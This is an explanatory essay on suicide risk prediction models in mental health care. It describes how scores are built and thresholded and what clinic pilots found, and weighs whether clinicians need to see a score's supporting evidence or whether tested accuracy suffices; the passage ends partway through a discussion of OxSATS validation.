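# Should mental-health risk scores show their evidence? Clinician trust, accountability and the adoption of AI

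## Risk scores in mental health care and what the clinician receives

A mental-health risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome, such as a suicide attempt or a relapse, within a set period. Software computes it from information the health system already holds or the person supplies, and a clinician or care team receives the result. Much of the research and most of the debate concern suicide.

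Health systems want risk scores because the older ways of finding people at risk work badly. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) note in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* that about half of people who die by suicide in the United States had a mental health diagnosis or treatment in the year before. But clinicians' unaided detection of risk is hardly better than chance. Asking patients directly helps, though a third of suicide attempts and deaths occur among people who report no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire.

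Few health systems use mental-health risk scores in routine care, and people disagree about why. Many researchers and clinicians hold that a score is unusable unless the clinician can see the evidence behind it. Others answer that tested accuracy matters more than explanation, or that predicting which individual will attempt suicide is the wrong task. They are arguing about a notice on a screen, the calculation that produced it, and the work that follows for whoever reads it.

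### What goes into a score

Risk models usually draw on the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, visits, prescriptions and notes. They mostly use its coded parts, such as a diagnosis of depression or a dispensed drug, because a computer can count them directly. Many records also hold questionnaire answers. The most common questionnaire in this field is the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression form whose last item asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had "thoughts that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself". Outpatients who answer "nearly every day" are seven times as likely to attempt suicide over the next 90 days as those who answer "not at all".

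Clinicians' free-text notes are harder to use than codes, but they contain details that codes leave out. *Identifying features of risk periods for suicide attempts*, a study of mental health records from south-east London, compared notes and service use in the 30 days before a suicide attempt with those in more distant, lower-risk periods.

Phones can collect information about patients between appointments. Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock's laboratory followed more than 600 high-risk adults and adolescents after hospital or emergency care, offering them up to six short surveys a day on an app for three months, then one a day for three more. According to Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), the team analysed the answers and how long people took to open and finish each survey, and predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened.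 Some researchers also train models on social media posts, which a clinic would have to get from outside its own records.

The kind of data a risk score uses limits the evidence the system could later show. A clinician can check a coded diagnosis or a quoted sentence against the chart, but would find it much harder to weigh a slow response to a survey prompt, even if it predicts well.

### From record to score

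The example from here on is a model built by the Mental Health Research Network, a group of research centres inside American health systems. It estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within 90 days of an outpatient visit. Simon and colleagues trained and tested it on nearly 20 million visits by about 3 million patients aged 13 or older, in seven health systems, between 2009 and mid-2015.

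The researchers first converted up to five years of each patient's history into yes/no facts, such as whether the record contained a depression diagnosis in the past 90 days, the past year or the past five years. These facts, together with demographic details, questionnaire scores and combinations of facts, gave 313 candidate predictors.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a weight. To score a patient, the computer adds the weights of the facts that are true of that patient to a fixed starting value, then converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In an invented example, a sum of −6 gives a probability of about 0.25% and a sum of −3 gives about 4.7%, so a few facts whose weights add up to 3 would raise a patient's probability from 0.25% to 4.7%.

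Simon and colleagues used a technique called LASSO to discard most of the candidate predictors because they added little. LASSO penalises large weights during fitting, which pushes the weakest to exactly zero. The model for visits to mental health clinics kept 94 predictors. They fitted the model on a random 65% of visits and checked it on the remaining 35%, where it performed about as well. They built separate versions for primary care and for suicide deaths.

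The clinical facts with the largest weights included a depression or drug abuse diagnosis in the past five years, the highest answer on the suicidal-thoughts item in the past year, a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, a benzodiazepine prescription in the past three months and a suicide attempt in the past three months. These weights do not measure causes. Simon and colleagues give the example of a benzodiazepine prescription, which more likely marks a patient already at raised risk than creates the risk. The records also lack some facts a therapist would ask about early on, such as job loss, bereavement and the end of a relationship.

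### From score to flag

A probability alone doesn't prompt anyone to act, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a patient's score triggers a flag to the clinician. Health systems often set this threshold as a percentile. For example, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags the 5% of visits with the highest scores.

Three measures describe how well a flag works. Sensitivity is the share flagged among people who will have the outcome. Specificity is the share not flagged among people who will not have it. Positive predictive value, the measure closest to a clinician's experience, is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.

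Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next 90 days, and that a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 25 of the 50, along with 5% of the other 9,950, which is about 498 people. The clinic therefore receives about 523 flags, 25 of them for patients who will attempt suicide, so the positive predictive value is about 4.8%. The model does not flag the other 25 patients who will attempt suicide.

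The figure is low more because suicide attempts are rare than because the model is flawed. If the same model ran on a group in which 500 of 10,000 people would attempt suicide, it would flag 250 of them and 475 others, and its positive predictive value would be about 34%. Even at 4.8%, a flag is informative, because the people flagged have nearly ten times the group's average risk.

The real model comes out close to the invented one. Attempts followed about 0.6% of visits to mental health clinics, and Simon and colleagues report these results at different thresholds for such visits:

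| Flag visits above the | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 16.8% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| 95th percentile | 43.7% | 95.2% | 5.4% |
| 90th percentile | 58.3% | 90.3% | 3.6% |
| 75th percentile | 79.2% | 75.2% | 2.0% |

Further down the table, the clinic misses fewer attempts but handles many more flags for people who will not make one. No statistical rule can set the threshold, because the right choice depends on how much work each flag creates and how many flags the staff can handle. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found that none of the studies it covered had considered thresholds in terms of staff workload. For Simon and colleagues, a predicted risk above 5% seems to warrant a fuller assessment, and a risk above 10% should lead to a personal safety plan and a conversation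 about access to means of self-harm.

### What one clinic's staff saw, and what they had to do

*Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system with more than 600,000 members, tried the model in one mental health clinic. The clinician's schedule in the EHR flagged patients with upcoming visits if their scores exceeded the 95th percentile. Clinicians had to turn the display on manually, and some never did.

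Staff also received a "huddle card", a short handout for team meetings. It covered the reasons for using the model, the research behind it, where to find the flag, what to do about it, suggested wording for patients and the general kinds of data used to calculate the score. The flag did not show which predictors had raised a particular patient's score, and some clinicians told the researchers that they could not work out why a given person had been flagged.

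*Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pilot but gives the threshold as a predicted risk of at least 3% in 90 days, whereas Yarborough and colleagues give a percentile. The two descriptions are probably compatible. In the original validation data, the average predicted risk was 1.9% for visits between the 90th and 95th percentiles and 4.1% for those between the 95th and 99th, so a 3% threshold would fall near the 95th percentile.

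The flag changed one step in the clinic's existing routine. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 before every visit. If someone reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days or nearly every day, the EHR prompted the clinician to use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of structured questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour. When the model flagged a patient, the clinic expected the clinician to ask those questions even if the patient had denied suicidal thoughts or left the form blank. Clinicians presented this as "checking in". *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022), a study that interviewed patients, reports that nobody told patients about the model.

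*Reducing Firearm Access for Suicide Prevention* (Richards, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) describes the health system's procedure. A "yes" to the third question or any later one, which indicates some planning or intent in the past month, brings up a prompt to write a safety plan with the patient. The clinician records the plan in a template in the clinical notes, and one of its steps is to limit access to firearms, medication and other lethal means. The clinician has to do all of this during an appointment that the patient may have booked for something else.

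In practice, the flag seldom triggered the routine. Richards, Yarborough and colleagues counted 161 newly flagged visits among 4,789 between December 2019 and mid-March 2020. Of the 57 patients who had already reported frequent suicidal thoughts, and whom the old routine required to be asked the questions anyway, 54 completed them. When the flag was the only reason to ask, 11 of 104 did. These counts don't show whether the low completion was due to distrust of an unexplained flag, lack of time, or a display that nobody had turned on.

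Health systems can deliver the same model in different ways. HealthPartners, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, gave case managers a weekly list of the plan members in the top 2.5% of risk and expected them to phone everyone on it. López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues in Barcelona are developing an alert for emergency departments, described in *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (2026).

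None of these designs treats a flag as a finding that the patient is suicidal. In their *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* of the Network's model in three health systems, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) distinguish the statistical risk estimated by the model from the clinical risk judged by the treating clinician. A patient can have either without the other. Under the protocol, a flag prompts an assessment, and the clinician decides on treatment.

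### Hard to understand, or not displayed

Critics would call the Washington flag a black box. A black-box model gives users an output without reasons they can inspect, either because the calculation is too complex or because nobody displays the reasons. A therapist who sees only a mark beside a patient's name is dealing with one. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read directly how each input changes the output, as with a checklist that adds two points for a suicide attempt in the past year and one for a recent hospital stay.

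A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced afterwards, either by the model itself or by a separate method. For example, a second program might estimate that a recent emergency visit contributed most to a patient's score. Supporting evidence consists of the facts about the patient that a system displays as grounds for the score, such as the date of that visit or a sentence from a therapist's note. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually determined the output. If a screen lists a patient's depression diagnosis when a new prescription pushed the score over the threshold, the explanation is unfaithful, even though a clinician would find it believable.

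By these definitions, the Network's model was a black box to the clinic's staff, although its mathematics was not especially obscure. Simon and colleagues put all the weights and code in a public repository, so anyone with a patient's record could recompute the score and see which facts had raised it. The clinic's therapists had no display showing them those facts.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate calculations, and a random forest combines the results of many decision trees. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of model on the Network's data, with around 1,500 predictors, for *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*. Publishing every number inside such a model would not let a clinician follow it, so the developer has to add a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful to the model.

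The distinction between the two cases is not sharp. Shortreed and colleagues point out that even logistic regression becomes complex as the number of predictors grows, as it does in the Network's model. A patient who attempted suicide last month is recorded as having an attempt in the past three months, the past year and the past five years, and the model weights each separately. Whoever designs the display must decide whether to show the clinician these as three reasons or one.

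In *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues tested a prototype of a fuller display with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. It showed an invented patient's risk score, the top risk factors, and the absolute and relative risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days, with links to assessment tools. A list of top risk factors could come directly from a simple model's weights or from a second program's estimate of what drove a complex model's score, and it would look the same to the clinician either way.

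## The view that a risk score must show its supporting evidence

If a risk score came with its supporting evidence, a therapist might see that a flagged patient left hospital three weeks ago and has since started a new drug. People who think a score must show this evidence can accept that the model is accurate. They argue that a clinician who has only the number can't use it to choose a treatment, spot its mistakes, answer for acting on it or discuss it openly with the patient. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so the others may hold even if one fails.

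Modellers sometimes learn only after building a model that clinicians want to see the evidence behind its scores. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) follows two data scientists at GGzE, a mental health institution in the south of the Netherlands. They were building a model to predict suicide attempts and deaths within a month among inpatients with severe mental illness, using the records of 5,044 patients and aiming for an accuracy of 70% to 90%. They chose gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The model met their target, but nobody could see directly how it reached its scores. Clinicians who saw the results said that good performance would not be enough. They needed to know why a patient's risk was high to trust the score,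 account for their decisions and plan treatment.

The data scientists then made explainability a core requirement. At a meeting in November 2023, the team described the aim as "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". One member took extra training in explainable AI, and the team planned to design a dashboard with clinicians. GGzE has not yet used the model in care, so nobody there knows whether the dashboard would satisfy the clinicians. Hummel and colleagues heard the clinicians' objections only through the developers.

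### Choosing what to do

A clinician cannot choose a treatment from a probability alone. Two patients with the same 5% risk may need different help if one is drinking heavily again and the other has just left a psychiatric ward with no follow-up appointment. Hummel and colleagues argue that a clinician has to know which factors contributed most to a score, which of them can change, and which treatments might change them.

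Clinicians can act on only some of the predictors behind a risk score. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, point to models built for American soldiers and veterans. Their predictors include male sex and young age as well as factors a clinician can do something about, such as substance use disorder and weapon possession. In six of the ten focus groups that Bentley and colleagues held with hospital clinicians, participants suggested that a display should separate long-standing risk factors from those that vary over time.

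This reason holds in full only if changing the displayed facts would lower the risk. Risk models don't establish that, because their weights don't measure causes. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may mistake the displayed features for causes and treat those. They think clinicians should treat problems such as hopelessness and a lack of social connection, which may not be displayed.

A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. The display may only have to show clinicians where to start asking. A recent hospital discharge isn't something to treat, but it is a good reason to ask whether anyone has arranged aftercare. But the flag would prompt a standard assessment anyway, and that might lead to the same question.

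The wording of the display matters too. GGzE's records lacked several psychosocial facts that its clinicians thought important, so the data scientists used stand-ins. They measured the quality of the therapeutic relationship by the number of primary practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay. If a screen listed "poor therapeutic relationship", a clinician might try to repair a good relationship. "Four primary practitioners this admission" would be true and easy to check, and the ward could fix it.

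### Catching errors

Health records contain mistakes, and a clinician who knows the patient is well placed to notice them. For example, a score may be high because the hospital miscoded a recent accidental overdose as a suicide attempt. A clinician who knows this can discount the score if the screen shows the attempt, but if it shows only a flag, they have to accept or ignore the flag whole. Participants in six of Bentley and colleagues' groups worried about poor data in the record.

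In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, one clinician expected to open the explanation if the software's risk level disagreed with their own feeling about the patient, but probably not if the two matched. Checking only when they disagree catches mistakes that surprise the clinician but misses those that the clinician and the model share.

The argument assumes that the evidence shown is what drove the score, since otherwise inspecting it could not reveal a mistake. It also assumes that clinicians can tell the model's mistakes from their own, which is questionable because their unaided predictions of suicide attempts are hardly better than chance. Supporters can reply that noticing a wrong entry is much easier than predicting a suicide attempt. That reply is weaker when the entry is right but the clinician thinks it unimportant. A model is useful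 mainly for finding patients whom clinicians would miss, and the evidence about those patients may well look unconvincing to those clinicians.

### Answering for the decision

A clinician who admits a patient against their will, or sends one home who then dies, has to give reasons to colleagues, relatives and perhaps a court. "The software gave a high score" is a poor reason if the clinician can't say what the score was based on. In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue that clinicians cannot take professional responsibility for a system's recommendations without knowing the reasoning behind them, and that opacity is the main barrier to adoption. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of work on chatbots, adds that opacity can make problems hard to identify in time. It can also leave responsibility with the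 programmers, although the law expects professionals to show that their own actions were reasonable. GGzE's clinicians similarly feared that a black box would be harder to justify than an evidence-based protocol.

This reason holds only if the clinician's decision is based on the score. But a flag usually just prompts an assessment, and the clinician then decides from what the patient says. A clinician who writes a safety plan because a patient described a suicide plan can defend that decision without mentioning the model.

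The argument is stronger when the clinician's assessment finds no cause for concern, because the clinician must then justify setting aside a high score and can't explain why it was wrong without knowing what it was based on. But a list of risk factors on the screen is also a record of what the clinician knew. A clinician who overrules the score after seeing five alarming facts may have more to explain than one who saw only a flag, though how courts would treat either is a question of liability law.

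### Talking honestly with the patient

Mental health treatment depends on trust, and a patient may reasonably ask why a therapist has started asking about suicide. If the risk score shows its evidence, the therapist can explain that the patient was in hospital last month and has changed medication since. Otherwise, the therapist sees only a flag and has to be vague or not mention it.

Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors about hypothetical AI tools, including one that identified patients at risk of suicide. The doctors thought being open about such tools was important for patients' trust, but they wanted to decide when and how to do it. Some said they would avoid the term "artificial intelligence" with a patient who had a history of paranoia.

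In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a study about patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 clinicians would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with its rationale. They thought the rationale could also help them discuss the decision with the patient, for example when choosing an antidepressant.

This reason holds only if the clinician intends to mention the score. In both pilots of the Mental Health Research Network's model, the health systems had designed the procedure so that patients would not notice it, and none of the clinicians felt a need to bring the model up. Showing them the evidence would not by itself have made those conversations more open. The evidence also has to be suitable to share with the patient. For some patients, an honest explanation would be that they are young, male and unmarried, which would not help them.

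Most patients in the companion study to the clinician interviews were favourable, with conditions. Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 patients in three health systems. Forty-two reacted positively at first to the idea of predicting suicide risk from records, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Thirteen feared that raising the subject could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared coercive treatment, and some of these had already been through involuntary hospitalisation or a police check at home. Only one patient had both fears. The researchers respond to the first fear by citing a review of the literature, which found that asking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but they offer no comparable evidence about coercive treatment.

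These patients asked most clearly to hear about their risk from a clinician they already knew, ideally their therapist, who had proper training in talking about suicide. They noticed that records leave out things such as family history, access to firearms and chronic pain, but Yarborough and colleagues don't report a display of the model's reasons among their main preferences. We can't tell from the interviews how patients would react to hearing the evidence, because the patients from the pilot sites usually didn't know that a model had identified them.

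Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, came closer to that question. They read a short story to nine patients aged 8 to 25 and one caregiver. In the story, a new tool flagged an adolescent as high-risk at an appointment about something else, without the adolescent's knowledge. The interviewees thought such tools could open conversations about suicide and find people whom current care misses. They also worried about privacy, consent and autonomy, and that young people might avoid health care after a badly handled flag.

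The most direct support for openness comes from *Patients' Opinions about Knowing Their Risk for Depression*, a study of focus groups with 52 primary care patients in seven Spanish cities. The patients generally welcomed knowing their risk, and several suggested changes to their own lifestyles in response, which a patient could hardly do from an unexplained number. Patients may feel differently about learning their risk of suicide.

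### How much has to be visible

People who accept all four reasons can still disagree about how much a clinician has to see. A demanding standard requires showing both what goes into the model and what the model does with it. Here *x* stands for the facts about a patient, *f(x)* for the features the model builds from them, and *g(f(x))* for the score it calculates from those features.

On the input side, *x* and *f(x)* should match how clinicians understand the same facts, or at least relate to one another in a clinically meaningful way. A model that uses age and a test score unchanged easily meets this standard. So does one that adds age to the square of the test score, because anyone can read the formula. A neural network that turns a patient's notes into several hundred unlabelled numbers does not, unless its developers can show that those numbers preserve something clinicians recognise,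 for example that similar patients get similar numbers.

The workings, *g*, meet the standard if at least one of three things is true: someone can describe the calculation in a way that makes sense of how the inputs produce the output, the model's parameters have a clinical meaning, or the user can explore how the output changes with the inputs. Logistic regression satisfies all three. Each of its weights translates into an odds ratio, so a weight of 0.7 means that a one-unit increase in the input about doubles the odds of the outcome. The screen can present the result in a familiar form, such as "5 in 100 patients like this one".

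The last of the three conditions is much easier to meet than the others. Developers can attach a what-if panel to almost any model, and a clinician could then change "recent discharge" to "no" and see the score fall without learning why. Whether a complex model passes therefore depends largely on how much weight one gives such a panel.

The case for a strict standard is stronger in psychiatry than in much of medicine. Symptoms, diagnoses and outcomes are linked only by probabilities, and the same symptom can belong to several disorders, so clinicians have no firm mechanism against which to check a score. The standard favours a two-stage design. Developers use complex methods to find which facts predict the outcome, then build a simple model from those facts and test it on new patients. If the raw data are too complicated for a simple model to use directly, developers can limit the opaque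 part to a first step that produces a readable result. GGzE, for example, used language software to rate the sentiment of clinicians' daily notes, and it could feed that rating into a simple model along with the recorded facts.

*Developing a Tool for Identifying Clinical Risk From Free-Text Clinical Records* describes an interpretable model that uses clinical notes. Its developers favoured logistic regression partly because they could inspect the weights. Terms such as "hopeless", "impulsive" and "previous attempts" raised the risk score, while "supportive family" and "stable" lowered it, consistent with the service's own criteria for high-risk ratings.

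Readable weights can still mislead. GGzE's data scientists found that notes were full of phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and of template questions about suicidality, which their software misread. A clinician who sees "suicidal" on a list of reasons can't tell whether the patient expressed the thought or denied it, but quoting the whole sentence would make that clear.

Kandala and colleagues would rather explain complex models than replace them. They agree that existing tools fall short. SHAP, a common feature attribution method, gives each input a share of the credit for a score, but they say that a SHAP plot is only more data to interpret in a 15-minute consultation. They propose that a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, should turn the attributions into a short narrative, drawing on clinical guidelines and the patient's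 history. They acknowledge that LLM explanations risk hallucination and unfaithfulness. Clinicians can use a fluent paragraph more easily than a plot, but they would probably find its mistakes harder to notice.

### What clinicians say they want

The most direct evidence that clinicians want reasons comes from an online survey that Brown and colleagues ran from October 2018 to April 2019. They asked American mental health clinicians to imagine a record system that flagged patients at risk of suicide and explained each flag with a few clinical details. Over 94% wanted to know which features had led to a flag, and over 88% said that knowing them would influence treatment.

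The sample is small. Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* reports 139 clinicians, but 11 provided no data after consenting and 60 stopped after the questions about themselves. The percentages therefore describe 68 people, of whom 64 wanted the features and 60 expected them to matter. None of the 68 was a psychiatrist, and half listed suicide prevention as a specialty.

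The answers are also stated preferences, and respondents did not have to choose between an explained score and a more accurate unexplained one. They all imagined a flag with reasons attached, so the survey contains no comparison with a flag without reasons. Brown told Healio that clinicians who don't understand a flag might ignore it, which is a plausible inference, but the survey did not test it.

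Shown a list of possible features, 94% of respondents said that an increase in suicidal thoughts would change what they did, but only 31% said the same of cardiovascular conditions and 25% of middle age. Brown and colleagues found this worrying, because the features that matter most to a model often look irrelevant to a clinician. In the model for soldiers, for example, verbal violence was among the strongest predictors. Brown and colleagues expect clinicians to act on a flag only when the reasons look right, which would defeat the purpose of having a model. Showing reasons could therefore make clinicians less likely to act on some correct flags, and they recommend training alongside it.

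Showing the reasons for a score would not guarantee good treatment either. Most respondents said they would write a safety plan after a flag that came with an explanation, but about a fifth said they would use a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. There is no evidence that these contracts help, and they have some association with more self-harm.

Clinicians in all ten of Bentley and colleagues' focus groups also wanted to see the predictors behind a patient's score. This came up 49 times, more often than any other recommendation. The prototype's list of top risk factors may have encouraged the idea, and the researchers had invited some participants because of their interest in suicide prevention. Liability also came up in every group, and participants in eight groups wanted proof that the model was accurate or better than clinical judgement before anyone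 used it. Just over half of the 40 participants said they already received too many automated alerts.

Clinicians do not always ask for reasons. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* found that most clinicians did not particularly need to understand how software that reads electrocardiograms reached its result, as long as it was highly accurate. Part of the difference from mental health may be that a doctor can check the result by looking at the heart tracing, while a therapist has no comparable way to check a 90-day probability.

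### What clinicians who received flags reported

Interviews from the two pilots are better evidence than surveys about hypothetical flags. Between May and November 2020, Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators. Fifteen worked at Kaiser Permanente Washington and 13 at HealthPartners, the two pilot sites. The other 12 worked at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which was only considering the model. The researchers interviewed everyone involved at the Washington clinic and nearly everyone at HealthPartners. Of all the interviewees, 60% had a favourable first impression of the model, about a quarter had mixed feelings, and four saw little value in it.

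The hidden predictors bothered clinicians at both pilot sites. A HealthPartners case manager suspected that the model was reacting to medication changes and additional providers, which for some clients were signs of progress. If that guess was right, a list of predictors would have let the case manager discount those scores, which is the strongest case for showing evidence to help clinicians catch errors. Many flags at the Washington clinic also needed explaining. Richards and colleagues counted 161 newly flagged visits there, of which 25 were by patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and 29 were by patients who had not answered that question.

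Clinicians were just as puzzled by patients without flags. One in Washington knew of people with many previous hospital stays or suicide attempts whom the model had not flagged. Evidence shown only with flags would not explain these cases, so clinicians would need to be able to look up any patient's score and see what had kept it low.

Many interviewees feared being sued for doing nothing after a flag, or for acting too slowly. They saw a flag differently from similar information in a note or questionnaire. One wondered who would be liable if a patient on the list died while their clinician was off sick for a few days. Another thought that being the only person with access to the score would be a major liability, whereas a care team could share that liability. Some who voiced this fear worked at Northwest and had never received a flag. The fear seems to be about receiving a warning at all,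 and displaying the reasons would not remove it. The interviewees asked instead for clear procedures and clear limits on their personal responsibility.

Other complaints had nothing to do with opacity. Case managers at HealthPartners recognised many of the people on their lists, who were already getting all the help available. All but one of the interviewees there said the biggest barrier was reaching patients by phone, and one case manager got through to about half each month. The same patients reappeared on the lists week after week, sometimes while still in hospital. Managers responded by letting staff decide whether to repeat a recent assessment. They also limited the calls to people who had been in case management within the past two years, which raised the completion rate but meant the programme reached fewer people.

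Clinicians were tired of alerts and of new procedures in general. One asked "how many different algorithms are we running right now?" In Washington, clinicians had to fit the extra assessment into short appointments, and some could not remember any training. Several never switched the flag on, so they would not have seen an explanation attached to it. Yarborough and colleagues did not measure how much each of these problems reduced the use of the model, so we can't tell from the interviews how much opacity mattered compared with the rest.

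An administrator at Northwest said that clinicians there, who already used the Columbia scale, often objected to writing a safety plan when a patient's score came from suicidal behaviour long ago and the patient had come about something else. The clinicians could see all the scale's questions and answers, so they knew why the score was high, but they did not agree that it called for a plan.

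## The view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation

The clinicians at Northwest could read every answer behind a patient's Columbia score, but they could not tell from the answers how often patients with that score go on to attempt suicide. Some writers on medical AI think this rate is what matters. In their view, a clinician may rely on a score nobody can explain, as long as researchers have tested it properly on similar patients.

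In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They name the philosopher Alex John London, who set out his case in 2019, as the leading figure among those who put accuracy first.

### Reliability without a known mechanism

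London contrasts medicine with bridge-building. Engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, and their explanation is a good reason to trust the bridge. Doctors usually know much less about causes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, although why it works is still uncertain. They justified both treatments on the grounds that patients improved.

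Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials later showed they were wrong. London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. A doctor who changes a treatment because a patient is old and has three other illnesses relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect and that may never have been tested. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of records and count its mistakes. If it makes fewer than a simpler model, London thinks anyone who chooses the simpler one exposes patients to avoidable harm and has to show a benefit that makes up for it.

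How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model has to be tested. Blackman and Veerapen point out that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. But this allows the loss to be zero. In suicide prediction from health records the loss seems to be small, since Shortreed and colleagues' more complex models did not improve on simpler ones. This supports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models from the start. In this field, London's argument is therefore more a claim about what earns trust than a defence of complex models.

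The usual counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked people with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care. It would be a mistake to use the model to decide who can do without that care, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. A suicide model might similarly give low scores to patients under constant observation on a ward, because they have little opportunity to attempt suicide. A clinician who ended the observation because of a low score would be badly wrong.

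London's rule is to use a model only for the task on which researchers have tested it. This would prevent the error only if someone realises that deciding whether to end observation is a different task from predicting suicide attempts. Accuracy figures would not show the difference, because the predictions match the records.

### Explaining a single patient's score

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that methods for explaining AI in health care can be useful in general, but not for individual decisions. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argue that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, also credit them with the point that explaining how a model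 reached its output does not show that the output is true.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection mostly applies to images. If software highlights part of a scan, a doctor may recognise a kidney there without knowing whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else. Entries in a health record have a plain meaning, so a doctor who sees that a patient's glucose drove the score can consider whether that is reasonable.

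This answers only part of the objection. A therapist who reads "discharged from hospital three weeks ago" knows what the model used. But suppose 100 patients have the same display and 5 of them will attempt suicide. The therapist can't tell from the display which 5 they are.

### A false sense of understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations made by fitting a second, simpler algorithm to a black-box model's predictions. The simpler algorithm can't match the black-box model exactly, or the black-box model would be unnecessary, so its explanations may not reflect how the model reached its predictions. A clinician who reads them feels better informed but isn't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

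They add that such explanations can change sharply when the input barely changes, and that an investigator who relies on one to find the cause of a mistake may look in the wrong place. Clinicians may also interpret the listed reasons to fit what they already believe. Hatherley and colleagues answer that an approximation can still help users predict how a model will respond to different inputs, much as simplified scientific models help people understand nature. They also note that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

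Babic and colleagues do not object to interpretable models. When software helps to ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because they think people are owed a clear procedure. HealthPartners' weekly list arguably counts as rationing, since it determined which plan members the case managers phoned. A flag that only prompts a few extra questions at an existing appointment is further from rationing.

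### How far the comparison with lithium goes

The comparison works for London's purpose. A psychiatrist can be justified in prescribing lithium without knowing how it steadies mood, so not knowing the mechanism behind a risk score isn't enough by itself to rule it out.

Lithium trials compared relapses among patients who took the drug and patients who did not. A validation study of a risk score measures how often the score was right, but a correct prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. The equivalent of a lithium trial would test the risk flag together with the assessment and safety plan that follow it.

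Lithium also stays the same, whereas a risk score depends on what staff record. A new diagnostic code, a different questionnaire or a change in who comes to the clinic can alter its accuracy even if the model itself is unchanged. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen cite software for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Drug trials don't transfer perfectly either, since, as Cinà and colleagues note, they often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date.

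Another difference is that a psychiatrist can see whether a patient on lithium gets better, while a clinician gets almost no such feedback on a risk flag. If 5% of flagged patients attempt suicide, a therapist who sees 19 of them make no attempt has learned very little about whether the score is accurate.

One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review adds that doctors know which considerations led them to prescribe lithium, and so can hold back from prescribing it if the patient is unlike those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can likewise compare a patient with the people whose data the model was trained on. Clinicians can do this only if the developers publish a description of those people.

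These differences are mostly a reason to test scores more often than drugs, and less a reason to explain them. A recent study of OxSATS illustrates why. This model, built from Swedish registers, estimates the risk of suicide within 12 months from 11 routinely recorded predictors, and anyone can use its online calculator. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after harming themselves, of whom 106 died by suicide within a year.

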